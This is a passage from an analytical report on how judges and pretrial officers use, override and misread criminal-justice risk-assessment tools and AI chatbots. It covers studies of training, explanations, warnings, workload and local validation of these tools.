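In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) suggest that a risk score could prompt judges to override their own hunches, as distinct from overriding the algorithm's recommendation. The model draws on the legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who argue that judges mostly decide by quick intuition and should check it with slower, deliberate reasoning. The paper does not test whether a score has this effect, but uses the idea to interpret interviews with judges in three cities that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early.

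The interviews give some reason to doubt that a score corrects judges' hunches. All the judges found some value in the tool, but those who liked it most tended to say it confirmed what they had already decided. A score cannot correct a hunch if the judge consults it only for reassurance. These judges thought the tool would be more useful to their younger and less experienced colleagues. Judges in Pennsylvania gave the same reason for not using their own tool, but the mid-Atlantic results do not support it.

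One judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. Neither the mid-Atlantic nor the Dane County results support such a large gain.

The judges had better reasons for some of their departures. In domestic violence cases, they wanted to see the victim's statement and a lethality assessment as well as the score. One judge was inclined to override recommendations to detain people who repeatedly faced public nuisance charges. These defendants scored high because they often missed court, and she thought jailing them was counterproductive.

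Other doubts came from habit. Some courts had previously used an instrument with different factors, and their judges found the new one disorienting because it lacked them. Part of what a judge experiences as professional intuition may therefore come from the court's previous tool.

### What Virginia's judges believed and did

Judges who approve of risk assessment in principle don't necessarily follow it. Virginia provides the clearest evidence because researchers there obtained both sentencing records and judges' opinions. In the winter of 2017–18, they surveyed all 161 judges of the state's circuit courts, which try felonies, and 85 replied. Eight in ten said that sentences for drug and property offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account, and as many said they were familiar with the state's risk assessment instrument. About half said they always or almost always considered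 its results, and another third said they usually did.

Judges can consider a recommendation without following it. A third of the judges who replied relied mainly on their own experience. One reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." In the 2016 fiscal year, only 42% of the offenders whom the instrument classed as low risk received the alternative sentence for which they qualified.

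The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative sentence ranged from 7% to 85% between judges. This range partly reflects chance rather than judges' attitudes, because Virginia had only 3,396 low-risk offenders that year, or about 21 for each judge. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences between the state's 31 judicial circuits, which had an average of about 110 low-risk offenders each. Their rates ranged from 22% to 67%. If every circuit had the same underlying rate, one of average size would rarely fall outside a range of about 30% to 55%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect local treatment programmes and different kinds of cases, as well as culture.

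The survey also included a question about a rule that would require judges to give a written reason whenever they refused a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten expected the rule to increase the use of alternatives, but two-thirds opposed it. The judges who commented complained mostly about paperwork and delay. Their complaints may be justified, but the answers also suggest that many judges thought the rule would sometimes lead judges to grant an alternative rather than explain a refusal.

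### Four explanations for resistance

There is little good evidence that judges who believe in risk assessment use it, which weakens the simplest explanation for why judges disregard it, that they distrust it. In Pennsylvania, judges who were enthusiastic about risk assessment mostly ignored the state's tool, and Virginia's judges endorsed the principle far more often than they followed the recommendations. Some judges also seem to follow recommendations based on scores that they do not usually agree with. In a 2019 national survey cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations.

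Threatened autonomy is an explanation that fits Christin's fieldwork, where legal professionals feared that managers would use the tools to monitor them. It fits less well in Pennsylvania, where managers were not using the instrument to monitor judges and a box that suggests more information hardly limits a judge's choices. Some judges there still spoke of robots and formulas, perhaps because they were reacting to risk assessment in general, and a judge can object to a tool on principle without knowing where it is on the form.

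Judges' fear of voters and newspapers better explains which recommendations they reject than whether they use a tool at all. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges followed harsh recommendations more closely just before a re-election vote. In Esthappan's study, judges stood for re-election in the southern and western counties, but those in the northwestern and midwestern counties seemed more worried about the political legitimacy of the scores, because bail reform had become a public controversy there. Publicity may therefore matter more than elections. In Pennsylvania, neither could have had much influence through the label, because most judges never noticed it.

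Organisational routine best explains what happened in Pennsylvania, and it also helps explain what happened in Kentucky. Esthappan cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then, as official support for the tool faded, fell just as sharply. By 2015 the state was releasing a smaller share of defendants than before its 2011 law. Albright's figures stop in 2013, so the large effect she measured may have been temporary.

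New Jersey had a different experience with the Public Safety Assessment. Its jails held almost 9,000 people awaiting trial in 2016 and about 5,000 at the end of 2018. When it adopted the tool, the state also replaced its money bail system and gave judges a structured procedure for making release decisions, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the decline.

The problem with routine as an explanation is that researchers can apply it to almost any result afterwards. They can say that a tool judges ignore did not fit their routine and that one they use did. Pennsylvania could test the explanation by printing the recommendation prominently at the top of the form in randomly chosen courts and leaving it where it is in the others. If the change led judges to order more reports without improving their opinion of the tool, routine would be the main explanation. If it made no difference,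 their opinion of the tool or of the reports would be a more likely cause.

The four explanations probably apply to different tools. Judges can overlook a recommendation that is hard to find and can be ignored without consequence. When a recommendation is read aloud in open court with a reporter present, they have to think about who will blame them.

### Independence without examination

A strong tradition of judicial independence can protect defendants from a bad tool. If Pennsylvania's instrument had given dangerous advice, it would have harmed very few people, because judges tended to disregard it. But that habit would have blocked good advice just as completely, and the interviews contain little sign that judges had weighed one effect against the other.

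Adherence figures would be especially misleading in such a court. Suppose the Pennsylvania tool labels 40 of 100 defendants "Additional Information" and the other 60 "NA", and we treat "NA" as advice not to order a report. A judge who orders a report on everyone matches the tool in 40 cases, while one who never orders a report matches it in 60. The second judge appears to follow the tool more closely, although neither looked at the label.

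People outside the courtroom found most of the tool's known faults. In 2019 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited it for the Commission. They advised against using a separate scale for violent crime because it produced too many false alarms, and recommended a higher cut-off for the high-risk category. The Commission accepted both recommendations but rejected two others, to drop the high-risk category and to stop using gender as a factor. After public testimony that arrests partly reflect racial profiling by police, the Commission also changed the tool to predict reconviction instead of rearrest. The audit and these changes came before any judge received a recommendation from the tool.

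The judges Pruss interviewed did not always have evidence for their scepticism about the tool. One knew that the audit had found the high-risk category less accurate than the low-risk one, and worried about its effect on minorities. Another mistakenly thought the tool was biased in favour of sex offenders.

The judges in DeMichele and colleagues' study varied just as much. Most thought the Public Safety Assessment would reduce racial disparities or leave them unchanged, because race is not one of its factors. But a tool that leaves out race and counts previous convictions can still give higher scores to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods, as one judge in the study pointed out. She could take this into account when she read a defendant's record, whereas a judge who believed the score was neutral had no reason to.

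Legal culture also accustoms judges to asking for evidence and reasons, which would help them examine a tool. Some applied this habit to algorithms. One judge wanted proof, from local data, that the Public Safety Assessment's factors predicted behaviour in that jurisdiction. Similarly, the Pennsylvania judge asked to see the calculation. Judges like these might be equally protective of their independence, but they would use it to question the tool and could accept a good answer.

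Judges can protect defendants by ignoring a tool only while it is easy to ignore. A legislature can make that harder by having the score displayed prominently, making the recommendation the default or requiring reasons for every departure. A judge who had never learned what the score measures would then have to decide which recommendations to reject, without having learned anything more about the tool's errors since it was introduced.

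## Do training, explanations and warnings help judges catch errors?

Training changes how judges use an algorithm, but researchers have not yet shown that it helps judges notice when the algorithm is wrong. The most detailed evidence on explanations comes from only eight judges, and the best experiment on written warnings used lay people.

A course for judges can teach them what a tool's output means, teach them how often and where the tool goes wrong, and give them practice in finding wrong output. A judge who knows what the output means will understand that even a defendant with the worst score for missing court is more likely than not to appear. If she has also learned about the tool's errors, she will know that staff can wrongly count a court date that a defendant missed while in jail. But if she has never practised looking for that mistake, she may still overlook it on a busy morning.

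Pennsylvania's training largely failed at the simplest aim, teaching judges what the tool showed, since most of the judges Pruss interviewed misunderstood it. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did learn how the scoring worked. A recent course in Pakistan went further by giving judges repeated practice in checking a chatbot's answers.

### Explanations that judges ignored

An explanation could help a judge catch errors by showing which facts a recommendation depends on. A counterfactual explanation does this by listing small changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. Formally, it is the solution to a search:

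- find the record x′ closest to the real record x for which the tool's recommendation f(x′) is different from f(x)

For the man with the miscounted date, the explanation in New Orleans would show that one fewer recent missed court date would move him from a detention hearing to release with intensive supervision. A judge who read this would know that the date was worth checking with the jail.

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tried such explanations on eight sitting state judges from two states. All worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and they averaged 16 years on the bench. In interviews of about an hour, each judge thought aloud while deciding release conditions for several invented defendants. The judge first saw the charge, the risk factors and the tool's recommendation, then saw a list of single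 changes that would have made the recommendation stricter or milder, and could then revise the decision.

At first the judges thought the hypothetical changes were real. One asked whether a defendant with two missed court dates now had only one. Several were confused because the same page listed changes in both directions, which could not all be true of one person. When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges ignored the list and kept their original decisions.

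After four interviews, the researchers suspected that their instructions were the problem. They gave the other four judges a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how a judge might use them, then asked them to summarise the idea. All four could, but the explanations still did not change their decisions.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal education is part of the reason. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not what a formula would have recommended for a defendant with a different past. This explanation is plausible, though the study included no other profession, so the confusion may not be limited to judges.

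One judge came close to using the explanations as the researchers had hoped. The judge said it would raise doubts about the tool's mathematics if changing a single fact moved a recommendation from a monthly phone call to electronic monitoring. The judge could also imagine using the list in a hearing with lawyers present, to decide which parts of a defendant's past to ask about. Explanations may therefore be more useful when somebody in court can answer the questions they raise.

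### What eight judges can show

All eight judges badly misread an explanation of a tool they had experience using, which shows that experienced users can make this mistake and that it is probably common. If only half of all judges would make it, the chance of all eight judges in a random sample making it would be about 1 in 250. This sample was not random, because the researchers approached some judges directly and found others through them, but recruiting this way seems unlikely to favor judges prone to this particular mistake.

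The result on extra training is much weaker because it is based on four people. Even if the presentation would change the decisions of half of all judges, a random group of four would show no change one time in 16. A short presentation is therefore unlikely to work on nearly every judge, but it may work on some.

The study also did not test whether judges could catch errors. The recommendations contained no planted mistakes, so a judge who kept her decision may have been right to do so. The cases had no real defendants, and what judges say while thinking aloud may not match how they decide.

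The interviews show that judges can use risk scores regularly and still misunderstand the basics. One judge objected that a young defendant facing a single charge had a score of 2 for new criminal activity. The judge seems to have thought the score described the present charge, when it predicts a future arrest.

Another judge came away from earlier training believing that judges had a stronger duty to follow the PSA's recommendations than the trainers had taught. This judge reported having been asked to "go with the recommendations" because researchers were evaluating the PSA, and often did so even when the conditions seemed a lot to ask of the defendant. One of the study's authors, who had attended the training, said the trainers told judges that they kept the final decision, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

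One such judge is not enough to show how common the misunderstanding is. But courts often train judges just as an evaluation begins, and if other judges react the same way, the evaluation will overstate how much judges trust the tool. Some defendants will also receive stricter conditions than their judge thought they needed.

### A trial with 1,559 judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the results of the largest trial of AI training for judges, which took place in Pakistan. The researchers worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and adds footnotes citing the passages it finds, which judges can open to check. The researchers then randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups.

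One group of judges received a chatbot, JudgeGPT, and a course on how to use it, with six evening lectures over three weeks, home assignments and a final project. The teachers used examples of good and bad answers to show judges how to interpret the output and find errors in it, and warned them in general terms about bias and hallucinated citations. The judges also practised research, summarising and drafting with the chatbot, and checked the results against legal sources. A second group received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, which discussed the limits and biases of AI but not how to use JudgeGPT. A third group took the general course without the chatbot.

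| | Chatbot and targeted course | Chatbot and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges assigned | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Additional logins per judge | 56 | 10 | no access |
| Additional prompts per judge | 212 | 25 | no access |

The targeted course also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and ask fewer open legal questions, which the teachers had described as especially likely to produce hallucinations. This probably makes courts safer, since a judge can check a summary against the document in front of her but may have to run a search to discover that a precedent was invented. But avoiding risky requests doesn't show that judges can recognise a wrong answer when they get one.

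None of the reported outcomes measures that ability directly. The researchers estimate that in 2024, districts where a typical share of judges had taken the targeted course closed about 6.3% more cases than they would have without it. Appeals per case fell slightly, but the decline could be due to chance. Appeals are also an imperfect measure of judges' mistakes, because a litigant may appeal a correct decision or never notice a false citation. Mehmood and colleagues expect it to be years before they can study how often higher courts reverse these decisions. Their court records also cover only the chatbot and targeted course together, so the records cannot show how much the training added to the chatbot's effect.

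The researchers also used a language model to compare each judge's opinions from before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted course and 42% for those without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the measure is about as reliable as an expert reader. The criteria were clarity, the presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall quality, so an opinion could rate well and still cite a case that does not exist.

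The trial does not support the warning in an appendix to the paper that giving judges AI without targeted training may lower the quality of their opinions. The estimate for judges with the chatbot and the general course was positive, but too imprecise to settle the question.

The control group, like every other group, received some guidance on safe use, including a lecture on legal ethics and technology, so the trial cannot show what basic warnings achieve. About 55% of the control judges who answered the later survey also described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, presumably products such as ChatGPT. The trial therefore compares judges trained to use a purpose-built chatbot with a group that included many users of other chatbots.

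### Warnings and stated error rates

A written warning costs far less than a training course. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores to carry a set of warnings. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether such warnings work. Their 878 participants were American lay people with jury experience, not judges. The participants considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

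The warnings changed participants' estimates of the defendants' risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying who would reoffend. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the machine's predictions had low accuracy produced essentially the same results.

A general warning does not identify which scores are wrong. If a court responds only by overriding more recommendations at random, it will do worse, like Court B in the opening example. The warning helps only if the judge has another way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, such as a jail record or a lawyer's challenge to the score.

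A tool's error rate can even be a good reason to rely on it more, if people make more errors without it. In the COMPAS experiment with defendants from Broward County, the tool was right 65% of the time and unaided lay people 54%. Someone who learned only that the tool was wrong in 35% of cases might start to ignore it, even if her own predictions were worse. A court that displays a tool's error rate should therefore also display how often judges are wrong without it. That figure is hard to calculate, because courts can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

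Judges may respond to warnings differently from lay people, because they can ask for more information, which participants in an experiment usually cannot do. But a judge who sees the same warning in every report may stop reading it. The students in Skitka's study did no better when the word "Verify" appeared next to each instruction.

A more specific warning might work better. For example, the New Orleans bench card points judges in domestic violence cases to a separate police checklist, but it is not known whether judges who read the card ask for the checklist.

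Courts could also withhold advice when it is unlikely to help, as in the experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. That approach depends on the system correctly predicting when its advice would be useful, so it does not protect against errors the system cannot detect, such as a wrong entry in the defendant's record.

### How many judges have had training

The most widely quoted figure on AI training for judges, 9%, comes from a 2023 UNESCO survey. UNESCO (2024) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided AI training. The 9% is not the share of judges who have had training, because it covers guidelines as well as training and because the respondents included prosecutors and lawyers, as FAIR-PReSONS, a project on AI and the legal professions, points out. The survey received more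 than 500 responses from 96 countries, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*, but UNESCO's summary gives no response rate.

Later accounts have made the figure sound more precise than it is. The UN Development Programme's *Asia Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action* states that only 9% "have received any institutional training or guidance". An organisation can issue guidelines that its staff never read, so the share who have been trained may be even lower. It may also have risen since 2023.

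Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that UNESCO's Judges' Initiative has trained more than 36,000 people in 160 countries, but not all of that training was about AI. Apeejay News' *UNESCO's AI and the Rule of Law Toolkit* puts attendance at AI sessions at about 8,000.

In the best recent national survey of American federal judges, 45% of those who replied said that court administration had not provided AI training, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. For the survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. They replied between 2 and 19 December 2025, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

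That 45% is about 50 judges. The 390 who did not reply could have answered either way, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 10% to 88%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI were probably more willing to reply, and they may also be more likely to know what training their court offers. Only six appeals court judges answered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, so we can learn almost nothing about appeals courts from the survey.

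AI training for judges appears to be voluntary in the state courts, which handle most American criminal cases. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) quotes a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, which advises those courts. The consultant said the center did not know of any state court system that had specifically required judges to take AI training.

These surveys are mainly about chatbots and similar products, so they do not show how many bail or sentencing judges have learned what a risk score means. Most Virginia judges said they were familiar with their state's instrument, but nobody tested what they knew.

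### Protection from error or encouragement to comply

One argument for training is that a judge cannot correct a score she misreads or does not know she has received. Courses can also change behaviour. Judges in Pakistan moved away from the requests their teachers had called risky, and Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation bias. Checking a citation or a jail record is a routine that people can practise, and there is no obvious reason judges could not learn it.

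The clearest measured effect of training on judges is that they use the tool more, which gives errors more chances to get through. Suppose a judge in Pakistan fails to notice a mistake in 4% of the chatbot's answers. She would miss one mistake with the general course's average of 25 prompts, and more than eight with the targeted course's 212. The targeted course would have to cut the rate of missed mistakes by 88% to keep their number the same. The additional use may well be worthwhile, because she also receives many more useful answers and a slip in a grammar correction matters less than a false precedent, but the number of logins doesn't show whether it is.

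Training may also make judges more confident without making them more accurate. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in other settings, including one on doctors' choice of treatment, in which explanations made people trust a tool's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. The evidence from Pakistan is more mixed, since judges with the chatbot became more supportive of AI whichever course they took. The chatbot itself probably explains most of that change, rather than the targeted course.

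Training probably protects defendants from some kinds of error better than others. It is most likely to help with errors that a judge can check against a record, because a course can teach her which documents to open or whom to call. It helps much less with forecasts. Despite their training, most of the mid-Atlantic judges made their decisions less accurate by overriding the tool. A course that persuaded those judges to follow the tool more often would have made their decisions more accurate, so a rise in compliance after training is not necessarily a sign of automation bias.

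A court could test its own course fairly cheaply by giving judges one set of practice files before the course and another several months later. Each set would contain a few planted errors, such as a false citation or a court date that the defendant missed while in jail. The court would count how many errors the judges found and how much correct output they rejected, then compare the results with those of judges still waiting to take the course. Judges would also learn promptly and reliably whether they were right, which rarely happens in bail hearings.

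## What difference do time, staff and money make?

A judge who has learned to recognise a wrongly counted court date still needs somebody to find the jail record and a few minutes to read it. Several other people handle a score before she sees it, and each can add or remove an error. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), presented at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, describes their work. It draws on 74 interviews, mostly with pretrial officers, supervisors and data analysts, and on visits to eight jurisdictions.

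### Who handles a score before the judge

Riley did most of her fieldwork in Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies use the same bail instrument. It is separate from the state's sentencing scores. A score reaches the judge in five steps:

1. Jail staff ask the defendant whether he will talk to a pretrial officer, and bring him to the interview if he agrees.
2. The officer asks about matters such as work and drug use, and looks up his criminal history.
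3. The officer enters the answers, and the total number of points gives a risk level.
4. A table called the Praxis combines the risk level with the type of charge and produces a recommendation to release or detain.
5. The officer accepts or overrides the recommendation and prepares a report for the court.

The process can fail at its first step, the defendant's interview. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had declined interviews, to avoid arranging them. A defendant without an interview gets no score, and a public defender told Riley that courts hold a note about non-cooperation against the client. The judge may then read the missing score as a sign of the defendant's attitude when it reflects how the jail is run. One pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff and concluded that little could be done.

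Officers also disagree about what the questions mean. One told Riley that a defendant counts as employed if he works 20 hours a week, even for cash. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. A man who does 25 hours of odd jobs a week would be employed or unemployed depending on which of them interviewed him. Under the state's manual, past treatment can count as a history of drug abuse, but the manual does not specify how far back to look.

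Instruments that need no interview avoid some of these problems. The PSA uses only records, but somebody still has to decide which local offences count as violent. Riley found that in one state, some counties received finished scores from the state, others received the value of each factor, and others worked from raw data with little guidance. Two counties could therefore give the same person different scores while using the same published formula.

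Data entry seems to be a common source of error in courts generally. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 judges and other state and local court professionals, and respondents across all roles ranked data entry as the most error-prone task in handling a case.

### Why pretrial officers change recommendations

Virginia lets officers override the tool if they give the court a short written reason. Some never do, because they believe the tool works best when nobody interferes with it. Others override it because their definition of safety is broader than the tool's. One officer recommended detention for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, a risk the tool does not measure. Another added conditions for a first-time defendant charged with arson because, without any record, she had too little information.

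Fear of blame is another motive. One officer opposed release for people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that nobody could hold the pretrial agency responsible for a later attack. He preferred to "let the judge override me". Another agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect its staff's views.

These habits complicate Albright's idea that a lenient recommendation protects the judge from blame. An officer who changes "release" to "no bond" to protect himself removes that protection from the judge. To release the defendant, the judge then has to depart from a harsh recommendation in the kind of case where a mistake would cause the most outrage.

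State guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. In the opening example, where a tool was wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, this would allow 150 overrides. An officer who used all of them to correct errors would still leave 50 errors in place. The limit also doesn't prevent an officer from overriding 150 correct recommendations.

Officers have ways around the limit. They can formally accept the recommendation but add comments that encourage the judge to reject it. One officer admitted that in borderline cases he tried different answers to the questions about employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation would change. He sometimes kept the new answer if he thought it was legitimate.

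Riley calls all of these actions overrides, a wider meaning than a decision that openly departs from a recommendation. She classifies them by four attributes:

- **Formality:** how far rules or conventions govern the action.
- **Traceability:** whether a record of it exists and identifies the officer.
- **Observability:** who can see it, such as the judge or the public.
- **Enforceability:** whether it breaks an explicit rule.

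A formal override in Virginia follows a set procedure and leaves a written explanation that the judge can read. If an officer instead changes an answer about employment, the report and score look ordinary, so the judge has no reason to ask what the first answer was. The officer makes the change in an office or a jail, with no defence lawyer there to object and no journalist watching.

This also affects research on judges, because a study that compares their decisions with the recommendations in court files may measure agreement with the officer as well as the tool. If officers have already changed the recommendations they expected judges to reject, judges will appear to follow the tool more often than they would have followed its original recommendations.

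Riley's study shows that the score a judge receives can contain a good deal of human discretion, but she did not measure how often officers make informal changes or whether the changes are correct. An officer who has met the defendant may know that the record is wrong, and Riley accepts that officers' judgment can help in unusual cases.

Centralising scoring reduces some of the variation. Kentucky calculates PSA scores in state-run call centres, which makes it easier to train and supervise staff. But its Supreme Court directs officers to report on defendants' finances, past conduct and history of drug or alcohol abuse, and officers can use these reports to steer a judge away from the recommendation.

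### The judge's few minutes

Esthappan cites a figure of two to five minutes for American pretrial hearings, though people in the four large courts in the study reported anything from 30 seconds to 15 minutes. One judge received the reports only as the case began. Before the hearing, judges had only the police account of the arrest.

In three of the four counties, judges also described a public defender crisis that often left defendants without a lawyer. A lawyer is the person most likely to tell the court that a missed court date should not count toward a defendant's score. Defendants can say so themselves, but they may not know that the missed date affected their score.

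Judge Williams, one of the judges in the study, knew that the court might not yet have a defendant's full criminal history, but she still found very high and very low scores useful. A missing conviction can make a score too low, so a very low score deserves particular suspicion when the history may be incomplete. She would need time to check whether the history was complete.

None of the studies of judges discussed so far varied judges' workload and measured how many errors they caught. The claim that busy judges miss more errors is therefore an inference from research on other professions, where competing tasks make people worse at monitoring a machine. Judge Brown's admission that he goes straight to the number when he is unprepared supports this claim, but he is one judge describing his own habits.

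Researchers could use court records to test whether having more time helps judges resist wrong scores. They would identify scores that staff had miscalculated, then compare how often judges departed from them on busy and quiet shifts. The shifts would have to fall at the same time of the week, because people arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning. If judges departed from wrong scores more often on quiet shifts, but not from correct ones, that would suggest that time helps.

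### A model of exposure and capacity

A court's workload could also change how judges respond to a tool over many cases. Raji and Liu (2025) model this mathematically in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They define a judge's responsiveness as the chance that she follows a recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently.

In their exposure model, a judge who sees scores more often follows them more, because people prefer to decide cases in a consistent way. In their capacity model, she can respond to only so many high-risk predictions, and follows the tool less as they become more common. A county might reach this point because it has too few supervision places, for example. In simple form:

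- exposure: responsiveness = b + a × share of earlier cases with a score
- capacity: responsiveness = b − a × share of earlier cases with a high-risk flag

Here b is the judge's starting level of responsiveness and a is the strength of the effect. In the linear version that Raji and Liu simulated, a is 1 − b in the exposure model, so responsiveness can rise to 100%, and b in the capacity model, so responsiveness can fall to zero.

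Suppose a judge's starting level is 40%, half of her cases carry a score, and the tool flags 30% of the defendants it scores as high risk. In the exposure model, her responsiveness is 40% + 60% × 50%, or 70%. In the capacity model, she has seen a flag in 15% of her cases (50% × 30%), so her responsiveness is 40% − 40% × 15%, or 34%. The table shows how these results change if the court uses scores in every case or flags more defendants.

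| Judge's responsiveness | Scores in half of cases | Scores in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure model | 70% | 100% |
| Capacity model, 30% flagged | 34% | 28% |
| Capacity model, 60% flagged | 28% | 16% |

If the capacity model is right, judges may pay less attention to the tool when a county lowers its cut-off for "high risk" as a precaution. This would not be good resistance, because neither formula depends on whether the recommendation is correct. An overloaded judge becomes less willing to follow good advice as well as bad.

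The model also matters for interpreting the Dane County trial, in which one judge saw the printout in about half of cases. In the example above, such a trial would capture only 70% of the effect of giving scores in every case under the exposure model. Under the capacity model, with 30% flagged, it would overstate that effect by about a fifth. Raji and Liu ran simulations with the Dane County data, but their simulated judges behaved as the formulas required, so the results show how such a trial could mislead without showing that this one did.

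Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence on scarce resources is mixed, since some studies have found that people under pressure rely on algorithms more. The findings may differ because they concern different shortages. A judge who is short of time can save some by following the score, but a court with too few supervision places cannot act on every high score, however much the judge trusts it.

Their third model, in which judges lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes, fits bail hearings less well, because judges often cannot tell whether a prediction was wrong.

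### What a local validation needs

A judge cannot tell from her own cases whether a tool predicts well in her county. That takes a validation study, which compares scores with outcomes for many local defendants. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. The council, which oversees the state's courts, published a study of its pilot counties in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021).

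The analysts had to combine jail bookings from sheriffs, risk scores from probation departments, case records from the courts and arrest data from the state's Department of Justice. Most counties kept these in separate systems, and the analysts could not match all the records. They also had to exclude anyone whose case was still open or who was not released before trial. Of the 134,253 bookings with an assessment, 23,353 remained.

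| | Los Angeles | Napa | Modoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings with an assessment | 72,594 | 441 | 173 |
| Those with a completed case | 29,926 | 200 | 16 |
| Those also released before trial | 13,247 | 45 | 4 |

The council required more than 200 usable cases for a basic validation, and at least 1,000 cases overall, with more than 200 in each group, to test for racial or gender bias. Eight of the 15 local programmes with published figures were too small for any validation of their own, and only three were large enough for the bias tests.

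If Modoc's data covered the same 15 months as most counties' data, the county would need more than 60 years to reach 200 cases at that rate. The pandemic slowed the courts during this period and many cases had not finished, so the actual time needed is probably shorter. Even so, a county of Modoc's size is very unlikely to collect enough cases within the three years the law allows.

Even 200 cases is a small sample for testing how well the tool predicts a rare outcome like violence. About one in ten of the released defendants had a new violent arrest, so a county with 200 cases would have about 20 such arrests.

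Pooling counties that use the same tool provides enough cases to validate it, but the pooled result can hide problems in small counties. Los Angeles supplied 89% of the cases in the council's validation of the PSA, while Calaveras supplied 63 cases and Tuolumne 17. The tool worked reasonably well across the pooled group, but that result doesn't show whether it worked well in Calaveras or Tuolumne. If Calaveras staff recorded missed court dates incorrectly, the pooled result would hardly change.

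Even with more cases, the analysts could not have separated the tool's accuracy from the effects of supervision, because the data on supervision were too poor to use. If a high-scoring defendant stayed out of trouble, the score may have been wrong, or weekly check-ins may have helped.

Courts also have to repeat validation, because policing, court practice and the people arrested all change. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB36* would have required it every six months, which few of these counties could have managed. Some places do repeat their studies, and Kentucky and Minnesota each appear twice in a list by NAPSA (2024), an association of American pretrial agencies. But Kentucky's 2023 study did not test for racial bias, and Minnesota's 2021 study did not test for gender bias, so a tool can pass validation without being tested for one of the main concerns about it.

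### Money and analysts

California allocates $70 million a year to its pretrial release programme, according to Judicial Council of California (2026). This supports the programme as a whole, and the available budget figures do not show how much a validation study costs.

The cost of a study probably depends more on how many data systems the analysts must connect than on how many defendants they study. If a study cost an invented $100,000 in every county, it would cost about $1.40 per assessed booking in Los Angeles and $578 in Modoc. A small court could reasonably decide to spend the money on a clerk instead.

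Many courts are short of clerks. In the 2026 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 59% of respondents reported staff shortages in the past year. Of these, 72% expected shortages among clerks to continue. Thomson Reuters' *U.S State Courts are cautious about GenAI* (2025) reported that 68% had staff shortages a year earlier. The improvement could be due to chance, since the 2026 survey had only 116 respondents. Thomson Reuters sells technology to the legal profession, so it has an interest in presenting AI as a remedy.

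Only 13% of the 2026 respondents, or about 15 people, said their court had assessed the quality of its data for AI. The published results do not show how many courts employ a statistician or data analyst, so we cannot tell how many could validate a tool themselves. One judge relied on AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law because funding problems had left the judge without a law clerk, who could also have checked the tools' work.

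Small courts can share analysts instead of hiring their own. In New Mexico, university researchers revalidated a pretrial risk tool for the state's court administration and largest county (Severson and Ferguson, 2024, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*). The National Center for State Courts offers guidance on AI through a consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute. This guidance can help a court write a policy, but someone still has to match jail records with court records.

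The Judicial Council of California seems to have reached a similar view after its pilot programme. In *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), it asked for resources to combine data from all the agencies involved and research support for counties that want to adjust their tools.

### Buying a tool or building one

A court can adopt a published instrument such as the PSA, buy a commercial one such as COMPAS, or use one that its state has built, as Virginia and Pennsylvania did. Building an instrument gives officials access to the formula and the power to change it, but it requires more data and expertise than a single county is likely to have. The PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases, while Modoc's study had four cases.

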